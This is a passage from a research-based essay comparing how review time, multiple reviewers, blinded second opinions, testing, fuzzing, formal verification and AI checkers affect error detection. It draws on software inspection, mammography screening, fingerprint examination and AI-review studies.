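Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied review speed, which determines how long a reviewer spends on each line. They used records from the Personal Software Process, a training course in which programmers write a series of programs and review their own work. Reviews at the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and over half of those in code.

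In *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, a dissertation on the same kind of records, Paulk (2005) compared slow and fast reviews of programs in two languages and found a moderate gap.

| Type of review | Faster than 200 lines an hour | 200 lines an hour or slower |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 42–44% of defects found | 52–55% |
| Design | 48–50% | 57–67% |

The ranges cover both languages, with and without outliers. For C++ designs, the difference could be due to chance. In Paulk's statistical models of code review, each extra hour per thousand lines went with a rise of 2 to 4 percentage points in the share of defects found. Reviews did not suddenly become effective at any clear speed.

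Programmers chose their own speed, so the more careful ones may have both read more slowly and found more defects. Kemerer and Paulk adjusted for each developer's ability and still found that speed mattered. But whether a code review kept to the recommended speed explained only 2 to 3% of the variation in detection. The detection rates are also too high, because they leave out defects that nobody ever found.

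The benefit of slow reading disappeared in the setting most like a well-run institution. Paulk examined 162 code inspections from a long-running project that maintained a high-reliability system, where most teams had four to eight inspectors. Inspections faster than the recommended limit, here 250 lines an hour, found about 72% of the defects and slower ones found 61%, but this difference could be due to chance.

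Paulk suggests that the project had so many other checks that a weakness in one hardly mattered. That would explain why few defects reached users, but not why hurried inspections found as large a share of defects as slow ones. Perhaps the teams slowed down when the code was difficult, which would hide any benefit of working slowly.

Long sittings can waste some of the extra time. According to mikeconley.ca, a developer's blog that discusses a vendor's large study of code reviews, reviewers find defects more slowly after about an hour. An institution with a week for review would probably do better to spread the work over several days than to schedule a few very long sessions.

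An institution also needs enough reviewer time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time each one needs, and C is the reviewers' total time. A team with 400 hours a month can spend ten hours on each of 40 reports. If AI helps the rest of the organisation write 400 reports, the team has one hour for each. Hiring and training increase C, but *Flow-by-Flow* argues that they can't keep up with the possible growth in AI output. For all but the most important work, an institution's real reviews could therefore come to resemble the short experiments.

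### Extra time with AI output

Few experiments have randomly varied how long people had to check AI output, and the clearest one used pictures. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) asked over 50,000 visitors to a public website to judge whether images were photographs or AI-generated. After each person's first five images, the researchers set the viewing time for each image at random.

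| Viewing time | AI images correctly identified | AI images that most viewers took for real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| No limit | about 82% | 17% |

More time made some AI images much easier to recognise. For one image, the share of viewers who identified it as AI-generated rose from 27% after one second to 70% after 20. But with no time limit, people did almost no better than with 20 seconds, and about one AI image in six still fooled most of them. People without a limit chose when to stop, so many may not have looked for much longer than 20 seconds. The images came from 2024 models, and the researchers had chosen the most convincing of more than 3,000.

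In a smaller study, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), people were right 54% of the time and took an average of 7 seconds per image. Their quick answers were close to chance, and their slower ones were more accurate. But they chose their own viewing times, and may have taken longer when they had noticed something worth checking.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared minutes of review with days for AI-written code, plans and reports. The nearest evidence comes from people making decisions with AI advice, and it is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, found that people relied slightly more on the AI's advice under time pressure. Their average reliance, measured by how far they moved towards the AI's answer, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. This fits the 2026 study of critical thinking in which people with enough time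 judged sources better.

Other experiments point the opposite way. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes earlier work in which people with more time were more likely to give up their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people deliberated for longer when more was at stake, but also tended to follow wrong advice more often. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), extremely persuasive explanations made people much slower without a corresponding change in accuracy. The last two experiments varied the stakes and the explanations, not the time available, so they don't show that longer deliberation causes mistakes, but they do suggest that people can spend extra time taking in the AI's argument instead of checking it.

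### Which flaws yield to time

Extra time helps most when reviewers have a lot of material to get through and would recognise the flaw if they reached it. In Kamali and colleagues' experiment, people gained most on images with objects that could not work as shown, such as a tennis racket with slack strings. Accuracy on these improved by 18% between one second and unlimited viewing, compared with 11% for images with distorted bodies or an artificial style. Faulty objects are often away from the main subject, where a quick glance misses them. Time probably helps in a similar way with tedious work such as recalculating every figure in a long table or comparing every quotation with its source, because reviewers are able to do each check and only need enough hours to do them all.

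Extra time helps much less when reviewers look for the wrong things. When Kamali and colleagues asked people why they thought an image was AI-generated, 61% of the comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned objects that could not work. But when the researchers examined the harder images themselves, they found faulty objects in 59% of them and faulty anatomy in 51%. The two sets of percentages cover different images, so the comparison is loose. Still, many viewers seem to have been checking hands and faces when the easier clue was elsewhere, and they might have spent any extra time rechecking the same features.

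Software testers have a similar habit. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite research in which people were four times as likely to write a test that would confirm their assumption as one that could refute it. A tester with this habit can test for a week without trying the case that fails. In another study they cite, people reviewing code noticed unnecessary statements over five times as often as missing ones. Rereading a plan may not reveal a missing safety check either, since nothing on the page draws attention to it.

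Extra time helps least when reviewers lack the knowledge they need. A long deadline lets them study the subject or ask a specialist if they realise that they don't understand part of a design, but it does little if they are unaware of the gap.

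## How much do more reviewers and second opinions help?

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports one of the few randomised experiments on team size in real working conditions. In 1994 and 1995, a team at Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment company, was writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form machines can run, for the company's telephone switches. Over 18 months, the researchers randomly varied how the team inspected 88 pieces of new code.

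Each reviewer first read the code alone, usually for no more than two hours. The reviewers then met with the author, and one reviewer paraphrased the code aloud while the group listed its defects. The researchers assigned each inspection one or two sessions, with one, two or four reviewers per session drawn from a pool of 11 experienced developers. When there were two sessions, separate teams inspected the same code, and sometimes the author had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team began.

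Two reviewers found as many defects as four. A lone reviewer in a single session found fewer, and the project dropped that arrangement after seven inspections. Two people inspecting separately did about as well as two who met, and two pairs did about as well as a team of four. Repairing defects between sessions brought no reliable gain, and with two pairs it doubled the typical wait before the last meeting from 10 working days to 20.

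These results are puzzling because the reviewers rarely found the same defects. In a typical inspection by two or four people, no defect appeared on more than one of the lists that reviewers made while reading on their own. Members of four-person teams also found about as many defects each as members of pairs. Teams of four should therefore have brought about twice as many defects to the meeting as pairs did, but their final lists were not longer.

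Porter and colleagues suggest that the larger teams lost their advantage during the meeting. About 30% of defects first came up there, but teams of four gained no more from meeting than teams of two. The larger teams also rejected a bigger share of the suspected defects their members had noted, and some of those may have been real.

The small number of defects is probably also part of the explanation. Inspections found a median of 12 real defects per thousand lines, and the average piece of code had about 300 lines, so a typical inspection found three or four. When each reviewer brings one or two defects, their lists will often not overlap, even if they read in much the same way. With so few defects, differences between pieces of code can also hide a real benefit from extra reviewers. Before the experiment, Porter and colleagues calculated that five inspections of each type could reveal a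 fairly small difference in detection, but they assumed 53 to 107 defects per thousand lines. If the code had far fewer, the experiment was less sensitive than they expected.

Porter and colleagues compared defects found per thousand lines rather than detection rates, because nobody knew how many defects the code had. They tried to estimate the total from the overlap between reviewers' lists but gave up, partly because there was often no overlap. Their results therefore don't show whether pairs and teams of four found most of the defects or missed most of them.

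The evidence against lone review is also weaker than the decision to drop it suggests. In a second paper, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) looked for other causes of the differences between inspections. The size of the code, its function and the presence of two particular reviewers explained about half of the variation in defects found. After adjusting for these, neither team size nor the number of sessions had a significant effect. One of the two reviewers, apparently among the best in the pool, was by chance never assigned to any of the seven single-session inspections done by one person. The project had good reason to be cautious with code its customers would depend on, but those seven inspections are a poor test of what one person can do.

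The Lucent experiment suggests that the choice of reviewers may matter more than their number. But it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from a third and fourth reviewer, so an institution can't conclude that they are useless.

### What meetings add and lose

The 30% of defects that came up in Lucent's meetings is at the high end of published figures. Porter and colleagues cite one estimate of about 25% and a study of 50 design inspections that found only 5%. They suggest that design reviewers may prepare more thoroughly, which would leave fewer defects to find in the meeting.

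When reviewers first find a defect in a meeting, something other than discussion may have exposed it. The meeting also gives everyone another hour or two with the code, and hearing a colleague paraphrase it may reveal a mistake they missed when reading silently. To measure what discussion adds, researchers have to compare a group that meets with the same number of people who work separately and merge their lists of defects.

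*The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* (Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) describes such an experiment with undergraduates. The students who searched together spent more effort in total and did not find more defects than those who worked alone, but they produced fewer false alarms. The paper also cites psychological research on why groups come up with fewer ideas than their members would separately. Only one person can speak at a time, people hold back for fear of criticism, and some leave the work to others.

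Meetings can also lose defects that someone has already found. A reviewer may let colleagues talk them out of a correct suspicion, or may forget why a line looked wrong, especially if the meeting takes place weeks later. Porter and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment with computer science graduate students in which these losses cancelled out the gains.

Reviewers raise many issues, and someone still has to sort the real defects from the false alarms. At Lucent, only 13% of the issues that reviewers noted while reading alone were defects that would affect how the program worked. The meetings eliminated about a quarter of reviewers' issues. Of the issues on the resulting lists, 18% were real defects, 60% concerned style or ease of maintenance, and 22% needed no change.

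A planned meeting may also help before it starts. Boodoo and colleagues cite a finding that inspectors prepare more thoroughly when they know they will have to meet. They suggest that many people could read the work while only a few attend the meeting, which would keep most of the benefit of extra readers without making many people wait to speak. An institution could also keep each reader's original list of flaws. If the review missed a flaw, the institution could then check whether nobody had noticed it or the meeting had dismissed it.

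### Larger groups find more, but ever more slowly

Boodoo and colleagues asked 16 professional software designers to inspect the same 18-page design for a sales system, which contained 19 known defects. Each designer worked alone with a checklist. The researchers then merged the designers' lists of defects in every possible combination to simulate teams of 2 to 15. Larger teams typically found more defects, but each added person contributed less than the one before.

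Merging reviewers' separate lists favours larger teams, because no defects can be lost in a meeting, but it also shows how easily a small experiment can miss a real benefit. Boodoo and colleagues simulated experiments that compared teams of two with teams of four, using detection rates like those of their designers. The experiments detected the difference 58% of the time with five teams of each size and 96% of the time with ten. The Lucent study had 26 single-session inspections by pairs and 13 by teams of four, but it could still have missed a benefit because its teams inspected different pieces of code with different numbers of defects.

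How many reviewers are worth paying for depends on how much a missed flaw would cost. In Boodoo and colleagues' simulation, when finding and fixing a defect later cost five times as much as it cost one inspector, on average, to find it, the most economical team had eight people without a meeting, or five with a two-hour meeting. When later repair cost ten times as much, the best team without a meeting had 15 people, the largest size they simulated. Diminishing returns are therefore a poor reason to stop at two reviewers when a mistake could put lives at risk.

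Even a large group can miss a substantial share of defects. In an experiment that Boodoo and colleagues cite, 27 graduate students worked in nine teams of three. The average team found 35% of the defects, and all nine teams together found 78%. Nine independent teams would have found about 98% if every defect had been equally hard to find, so some defects must have been much harder than others for nearly everyone.

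Thirty hired developers each reviewed a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven. The more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Years of experience and the number of vulnerabilities reported may therefore be poor criteria for choosing reviewers.

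### Pooling AI reviewers

AI reviewers are cheap enough that an institution can use a dozen on every document. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested how much this helps by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Some errors altered statements, and others removed important information, such as how a study calculated its main measure. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy, so the final set includes subtler ones.

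The reviewers were several versions of the general-purpose models Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, plus two commercial tools for reviewing papers. The best single system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together the general-purpose models caught 91, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93.

This is a large gain over the best single system, and much of it comes from the systems having different strengths. Refine.ink, one of the commercial tools, caught 57 errors, fewer than several general-purpose models, but adding it to the best model, which caught 71, raised the total more than adding any other system did. It was especially good at finding problems with study design, statistics and internal consistency. It cost about $8.77 per error caught, compared with about 4 cents for the leading general-purpose models, so its value depends heavily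 on whether the cheaper models have already been run.

Running the same model again helped less than using a different one. Litvak ran the general-purpose models on the papers three times, and the repeats caught no additional errors. By contrast, a second look corrected about half of people's misses in one of the letter searches by Wolfe and colleagues. Litvak did not change the setting that controls how much a model's output varies between runs, and more variation might have made the repeats more useful.

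All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the information on whether they had registered their plans in advance. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the favorable ones. If all the errors had been equally hard to catch and the 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard had missed errors independently, fewer than one error in a thousand would have escaped all 11. These seven look like systematic misses, so more systems of the same kind might not catch them. Litvak thinks a careful human reviewer would ask about the missing information, but did not test any human reviewers.

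Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is hard to tell how useful the pooled result would be in practice. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the 11 systems together made about 3,600, including duplicates. Some of these comments probably identified real problems in the original papers, but no one checked. An institution that pooled all the systems would have to sort through about 360 comments per paper to benefit from the 93 catches, and a tired reader might dismiss some of the correct ones.

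The exact scores are also uncertain, because an AI model judged whether each comment matched a planted error and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions. The ranking is already dated, since newer models have come out since the tests in March and June 2026. The overall level is still plausible. In a similar test that Litvak cites, which covered papers from eight subject areas, the best configuration caught 71.6% of planted errors.

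### A second radiologist

Breast cancer screening provides the largest body of evidence on second opinions. In many European programmes, two specialists examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Researchers then follow the women for a year or more, which reveals many of the cancers that both specialists missed. The prevalence is also realistic, as screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred.

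Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings in the southern Netherlands. The second reader did not know the first reader's decision, and the programme recalled a woman if either reader wanted to. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers added 82, an increase of 13%. The second readers also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer.

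Doctors diagnosed another 162 cancers before the women's next screening. Counting these, the first readers found about 71% of the known cancers, and the two readers together found about 81%. The second readers therefore found only a third of the cancers the first had missed. If they had found 71% of them, the pair would have reached 92%. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible on the X-rays, so this comparison may make the second readers look somewhat worse than they were. The result still fits the pattern in which the cases that early reviewers miss are harder to catch.

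Coolen and colleagues point out that the first readers might have been more careful if no colleague had been there to catch their mistakes. In that case, the real benefit of a second reader would be smaller than the measured benefit. An institution that adds a second signature to every approval runs the same risk, because each signatory can rely on the other.

A Danish study, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, measured a similar gain in a programme that sends disagreements between readers to arbitration. Across about 258,000 screenings, the first reader detected 63.7% of cancers and the full process detected 73.9%, with no increase in false alarms.

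The second reader can be an AI system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI system sent high-risk X-rays to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also helped the radiologists detect cancers. A single radiologist read the X-rays of about 90% of the women in the AI group, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review that covers the trial. Detection was still higher with AI support.

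| Programme | Comparison | Cancers detected | False alarms per 100 women screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | First reader, then two readers with arbitration | 63.7% → 73.9% | 2.2 → 2.1 |
| Southern Netherlands | First reader, then two readers without arbitration | 71% → 81% | 2.3 → 2.9 |
| Sweden | Two radiologists, then AI-supported reading | 73.8% → 80.5% | 1.5 → 1.5 |

The programmes differ too much to compare across rows, but the changes within each programme are informative. In Denmark and the Netherlands, adding a second person raised detection by about 10 percentage points. False alarms rose only in the Netherlands, where nobody settled disagreements before recalling a woman. Arbitration seems to filter out false alarms without losing much of what reviewers have found, and to do this better than Lucent's meetings did.

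The Swedish result suggests that replacing many of the second radiologists with a different kind of reader can be better than keeping them. A radiologist and an AI system probably miss different cancers more often than two radiologists with similar training do. But the AI system also chose which women would get a second radiologist and highlighted suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the second opinion itself.

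The trial's main result was also more modest than one would expect from the detection rates. With AI-supported reading, 1.55 per thousand women had cancers diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues could conclude that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but not that it reduced the number of these cancers.

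### When the second reviewer knows the first verdict

Many institutions show the second reviewer the first reviewer's conclusion. This saves time, but it can lead the second reviewer to endorse that conclusion instead of forming their own. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied this effect in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, using records of 1.1 million women from 43 English screening centres. Some centres hid the first reader's decision from the second reader, and others showed it.

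When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if the decision was hidden and 33.0% of the time if it was visible. Some second readers therefore seem to have accepted a recall they would otherwise have questioned. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, hiding the decision made almost no difference. Second readers seem to have been influenced more by a colleague's decision to recall than by a decision not to, perhaps because a recall is rare and points to something specific.

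Centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second reader recalled slightly fewer women, but Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in the number of cancers detected. The centres chose their own procedures, and the first readers also recalled fewer women at centres that hid their decisions. Hiding a decision from the second reader could not have affected the first reader, so the centres must have differed in other ways too.

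*Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* provides a cleaner comparison. It covers 87,487 screenings in a Dutch programme that alternated monthly between hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader and showing it. Screening detected 83% of cancers when the decision was hidden and 76% when it was shown. Hiding it also led to about four more recalls per thousand women. Cooper and colleagues warn that this result may not apply in England, where every disagreement goes to arbitration.

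An AI system can work under the same rule. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read each X-ray without seeing the AI system's result, so it couldn't influence what they noticed. If the system gave a high enough risk score, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it, and the people in the meeting could still overrule the system. The three readers together did better than conventional reading.

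In fingerprint examination, independent checks can work well, but checks that aren't independent can fail badly. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners pairs of prints to compare. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of different fingers and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of the same finger. Other examiners judged the same pairs without seeing these verdicts, and their answers would have exposed all of the false matches and most of the wrongly ruled-out matches.

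Seven years earlier, several examiners had confirmed the same false match. After bombs killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, the Spanish police found a partial fingerprint on a bag of detonators and shared it with the FBI. A computer search of the FBI's database returned a list of similar prints, including one from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner declared that Mayfield's print matched, and two colleagues agreed. Later, so did an outside expert appointed by a court at the defence's request. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police identified the print as another man's and the FBI withdrew its match.

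The two prints were unusually similar, which is more likely when a computer picks the closest candidates from millions of people's prints. Some of the examiners might have made the same mistake independently. But the FBI examiners who checked the match knew that a respected colleague had already declared it, so their agreement added much less evidence than three separate judgements would have. The Spanish police made their own comparison and told the FBI in April that the print did not match Mayfield's. The FBI stood by its examiners and arrested Mayfield the following month.

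## How much do tests, simulation and other tools help?

Running a program on the right input often makes a mistake much easier to catch than reading the code does, because the tester only has to notice a wrong result rather than the line that is wrong. Simulation offers the same advantage for systems that nobody can safely test. An engineer reading the design of a water-treatment plant may not realise that one pump is too small, but a simulated storm will show the plant flooding even if nobody suspected the pump.

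Tools can therefore catch flaws that extra hours and extra readers would miss, because nobody has to recognise the flaw. But somebody has to run a case that triggers it. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, 100 random tests have about a 1% chance of exposing the failure, and even 10,000 tests have only a 63% chance. A tester who suspects that the program mishandles leap years might expose it with a single test on 29 February. Testers who don't think of the right case may approve a wrong program that passes all their tests, as Wen's programmers did.

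Somebody also has to know the right result. Running a tax program takes a second, but working out what a family with an unusual pension owes may take an accountant an afternoon.

### Four ways to search one program

The most direct comparison of tools and people comes from software security. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) used four methods to look for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in a medical records system with nearly 4 million lines of code. They were repeating a comparison that Austin and Williams published in 2011, but on a much larger system.

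Two of the methods relied on people. In exploratory testing, testers attacked the running system however they liked. In systematic testing, they wrote 131 test cases based on an industry security standard and worked through them. The other two methods were automatic. Dynamic tools attacked the running system without access to its code, and static tools scanned the code for suspicious patterns without running it.

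| Method | Vulnerabilities found | Found by no other method | More severe vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static tools | 823 | 822 | 142 |
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 157 | 165 |
| Systematic testing | 37 | 11 | 32 |
| Dynamic tools | 23 | 13 | 17 |

Together the four methods found 1,033 vulnerabilities, only 30 of which turned up with more than one method. All four had only one finding in common, a setting that let error messages reveal details of the system. Static tools alone would have produced by far the longest list and still missed more than half of the severe vulnerabilities. Changing the method added far more findings here than a third or fourth similar reviewer usually does.

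The raw counts overstate how well the static tools did, because 233 of their finds were near-copies of one minor problem. Exploratory testing also had an advantage, because 62 students did it. Per hour of work, students found about 2.2 vulnerabilities by exploring, 1.2 with static tools, 0.7 with systematic tests and 0.6 with dynamic tools. But when the researchers used the static tools themselves, they found an estimated 18 to 32 an hour, so the ranking depends heavily on who uses the tool. Exploring can also turn up nothing, as it did in the earlier study when one person spent 15 hours on a different records system.

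False alarms varied just as much. About 98% of the static tools' alerts were correct, compared with at most 26% in the earlier study, probably in part because such tools have improved. One of the two dynamic tools raised 2,862 alerts, of which 2,597 were false, and a single rule produced nearly all of the false ones. A team familiar with the tool could have switched that rule off, but others might have stopped reading the alerts.

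Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the system had, so these figures aren't detection rates. Estimating the total from the overlap between methods fails here, as it can with human specialists. The static tools and the exploratory testers found one vulnerability in common, which would give an estimate of more than 150,000 vulnerabilities under Pólya's formula. Elder and colleagues conclude that an organisation that wants to find everything has to use as many methods as its resources allow. Their own work took four graduate students a combined eleven months full-time and twenty months part-time, in addition to their coursework.

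### Why random testing slows down

Fuzzing tests software by running it on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs while a program watches for crashes. It needs little human effort once running, so an institution can scale it up by buying more computers. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that Google had been fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in other projects.

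Böhme and Falk used data from nearly 300 programs to work out what more machines would add. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. But finding more bugs in the same time takes far more machines, and each additional bug may require doubling the number again. In their illustration, Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month and finds five more. An attacker who then used the same method would need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

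The reason is that a few flaws are easy to trigger and many are extremely hard. Suppose one input in a thousand triggers the easiest flaw, one in two thousand triggers the next, one in four thousand the one after that, and so on. A thousand random inputs will probably find the first flaw, two thousand the second as well, and four thousand the third. Each doubling of the number of inputs finds roughly one more flaw, so the tenth takes about 500 times as many inputs as the first. The formula for independent reviewers still applies to each flaw, with inputs in place of reviewers.

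Böhme and Falk simulated millions of machines by recording when discoveries came during ordinary runs and then compressing the timescale. This assumes that the machines share everything they learn instantly and without overhead. When they ran 32 fuzzers without sharing, these did not do much better than 32 simpler ones that learned nothing from earlier inputs. In practice, the same discoveries should therefore take more machines than they estimate. A team of human reviewers who never share what they find may waste effort in a similar way.

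The exponential growth in effort applies to a given fuzzer, and practitioners who responded to the work pointed out that a better fuzzer changes how hard each flaw is to find. For example, a fuzzer that is given the format of valid inputs spends less time on inputs that the program rejects immediately. One practitioner thought such improvements could cut the effort by orders of magnitude. An institution that has stopped finding flaws should therefore usually spend its next money on a different method rather than on more of the current one.

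Fuzzing also works best on flaws that cause an obvious failure, such as a crash. A fuzzer could run a payroll program a billion times without detecting that it underpays everyone, unless someone had given it a way to calculate the correct pay.

### Proofs that cover every case

A test covers one case, while a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many if it contains no mistakes. Experts normally check long proofs by reading them, but they could not finish checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture.

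In 1611, the astronomer Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 300 pages of text and a large body of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed 12 referees to check it. After about four years, the head of the panel reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct, but that they could not certify all of the calculations and had run out of energy for the task. The journal published the proof without the full certification it had sought.

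These referees had expertise, colleagues and years to work, which are most of what a short review study lacks. They may well have caught any serious error, and their 99% confidence turned out to be justified, but they could not remove the remaining doubt by reading.

Hales and his colleagues removed it with a different tool. They rewrote the proof in such detail that a computer could check that every step followed from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017) describes the project, which ran from 2003 to 2014. The core of the main checking program is a few hundred lines long, so experts can inspect it thoroughly. Readers now have to trust that core and check that the final theorem states Kepler's conjecture, which is far easier than following the whole argument.

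AI has made such proofs much easier to write. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a computer-checked proof of another famous theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof has 129 pages, and mathematicians took months to verify it. No person could check 13 million lines by reading them, but a program can check them mechanically. The reliability of that check doesn't depend on how clever the author is, which matters when AI systems are more capable than their reviewers.

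The same approach works for some software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs rely on. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Earlier projects of this kind needed years of expert work, such as the 20 person-years it took to verify the core of a single operating system, seL4.

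All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for continuously fuzzing open-source software, so they had already undergone random testing for a long time. Claude still found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and had to fix some of them before a proof was possible. This is the clearest sign that proving code correct can uncover flaws that more testing would have been slow to find.

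### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the library proofs cover 239 places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. They show that, for any input under 64 MB, the test program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs assume a simplified model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor.

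Within those limits, the proofs are far stronger than fuzzing because they cover every input, not just the ones a fuzzer tries. But they don't show that the libraries work correctly, so a library that turned every photograph upside down could still satisfy all of them.

Hillel Wayne, who teaches TLA+, a language for checking software designs, describes the limit this way: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify!" One example in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) is the property that no more than one traffic light at a junction is ever green. A checker can establish this for every possible sequence of events. But a junction where all the lights stay red forever also has this property, so the designer must remember to require that each light eventually turns green.

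Wayne also warns that a correct design doesn't guarantee correct code. The library proofs largely avoid this gap because they apply to the compiled code that the machine runs. The gap between the written property and what people want is harder to close. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing proofs now takes so little effort that the main difficulty is choosing the right properties and assumptions. They work for a verification company, which has an interest in selling help with this, but researchers without an obvious stake make similar points. Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, but doesn't feel very confident in a system on hearing that it has been formally verified, since such systems can still have bugs.

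Writing the properties down can expose flaws before anyone proves them. Tolmach and Klaus describe how an engineer at Anthropic had an AI model translate a piece of the company's software into a formal language, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They think this works because it forces people and models to state their assumptions. But someone still has to review those statements, and a missing requirement on a two-page list can be as easy to overlook as a missing line in a program.

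### Code that passed its tests

Ordinary tests have the same limit, and METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much they can miss. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct repair should pass. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests.

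The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for disagreement among maintainers. The adjustment was important because the maintainers approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. Some rejections therefore reflected taste, and many concerned style or project conventions. But other rejected changes broke unrelated code or failed to solve the intended problem, even though they had passed the tests.

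In this study, failing the tests was strong evidence that a change was flawed, though passing them was fairly weak evidence that it wasn't. Maintainers looked at AI-written changes for 27 problems, all of which had failed the tests, and found a valid solution to only one of the problems.

METR warns against reading the results as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after the first review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they usually run, so their real reviews might catch more.

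Simon Ritter, a software executive interviewed for LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), suggests the rejections may mean the projects had too few tests. This is plausible for the changes that broke other code. Once a maintainer has spotted such a breakage, the project can add a test that automatically catches every repeat, which is one advantage a long-lived institution has over a participant in an experiment. Ritter's explanation is less plausible for code that works but that the next programmer will struggle to understand.

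### Software that reads like a reviewer

An AI checker reads the work and reports what looks wrong, without anyone having to specify each case in advance. It can therefore catch kinds of error that nobody planned for, but like a human reader it can also miss errors and raise false alarms. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured both problems in a checker they built from GPT-5. One copy looked for mistakes in research papers, and a second tried to discard the false alarms.

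The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 papers that had already passed peer review at leading AI conferences and a journal. To measure false alarms, they examined 316 suspected mistakes in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes to be potentially substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a reader. The 60 papers weren't typical, because the researchers chose them from those in which the checker suspected at least one substantive mistake. Still, the original reviewers had missed all 263 mistakes, though they probably hadn't looked for many of the minor ones.

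The researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60.0% of them on average over three runs. It did best on mathematical mistakes, at 66.7%, and worst on wrong references to equations, tables or figures, at 53.8%. With so few planted mistakes, the differences between types of mistake could easily be due to chance.

The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. If 83% of these were real and they made up 60% of the total, the average paper contained roughly six or seven mistakes, of which the checker found about four. This assumes that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. They may be harder, in which case the checker missed more than this estimate implies. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one would probably find more.

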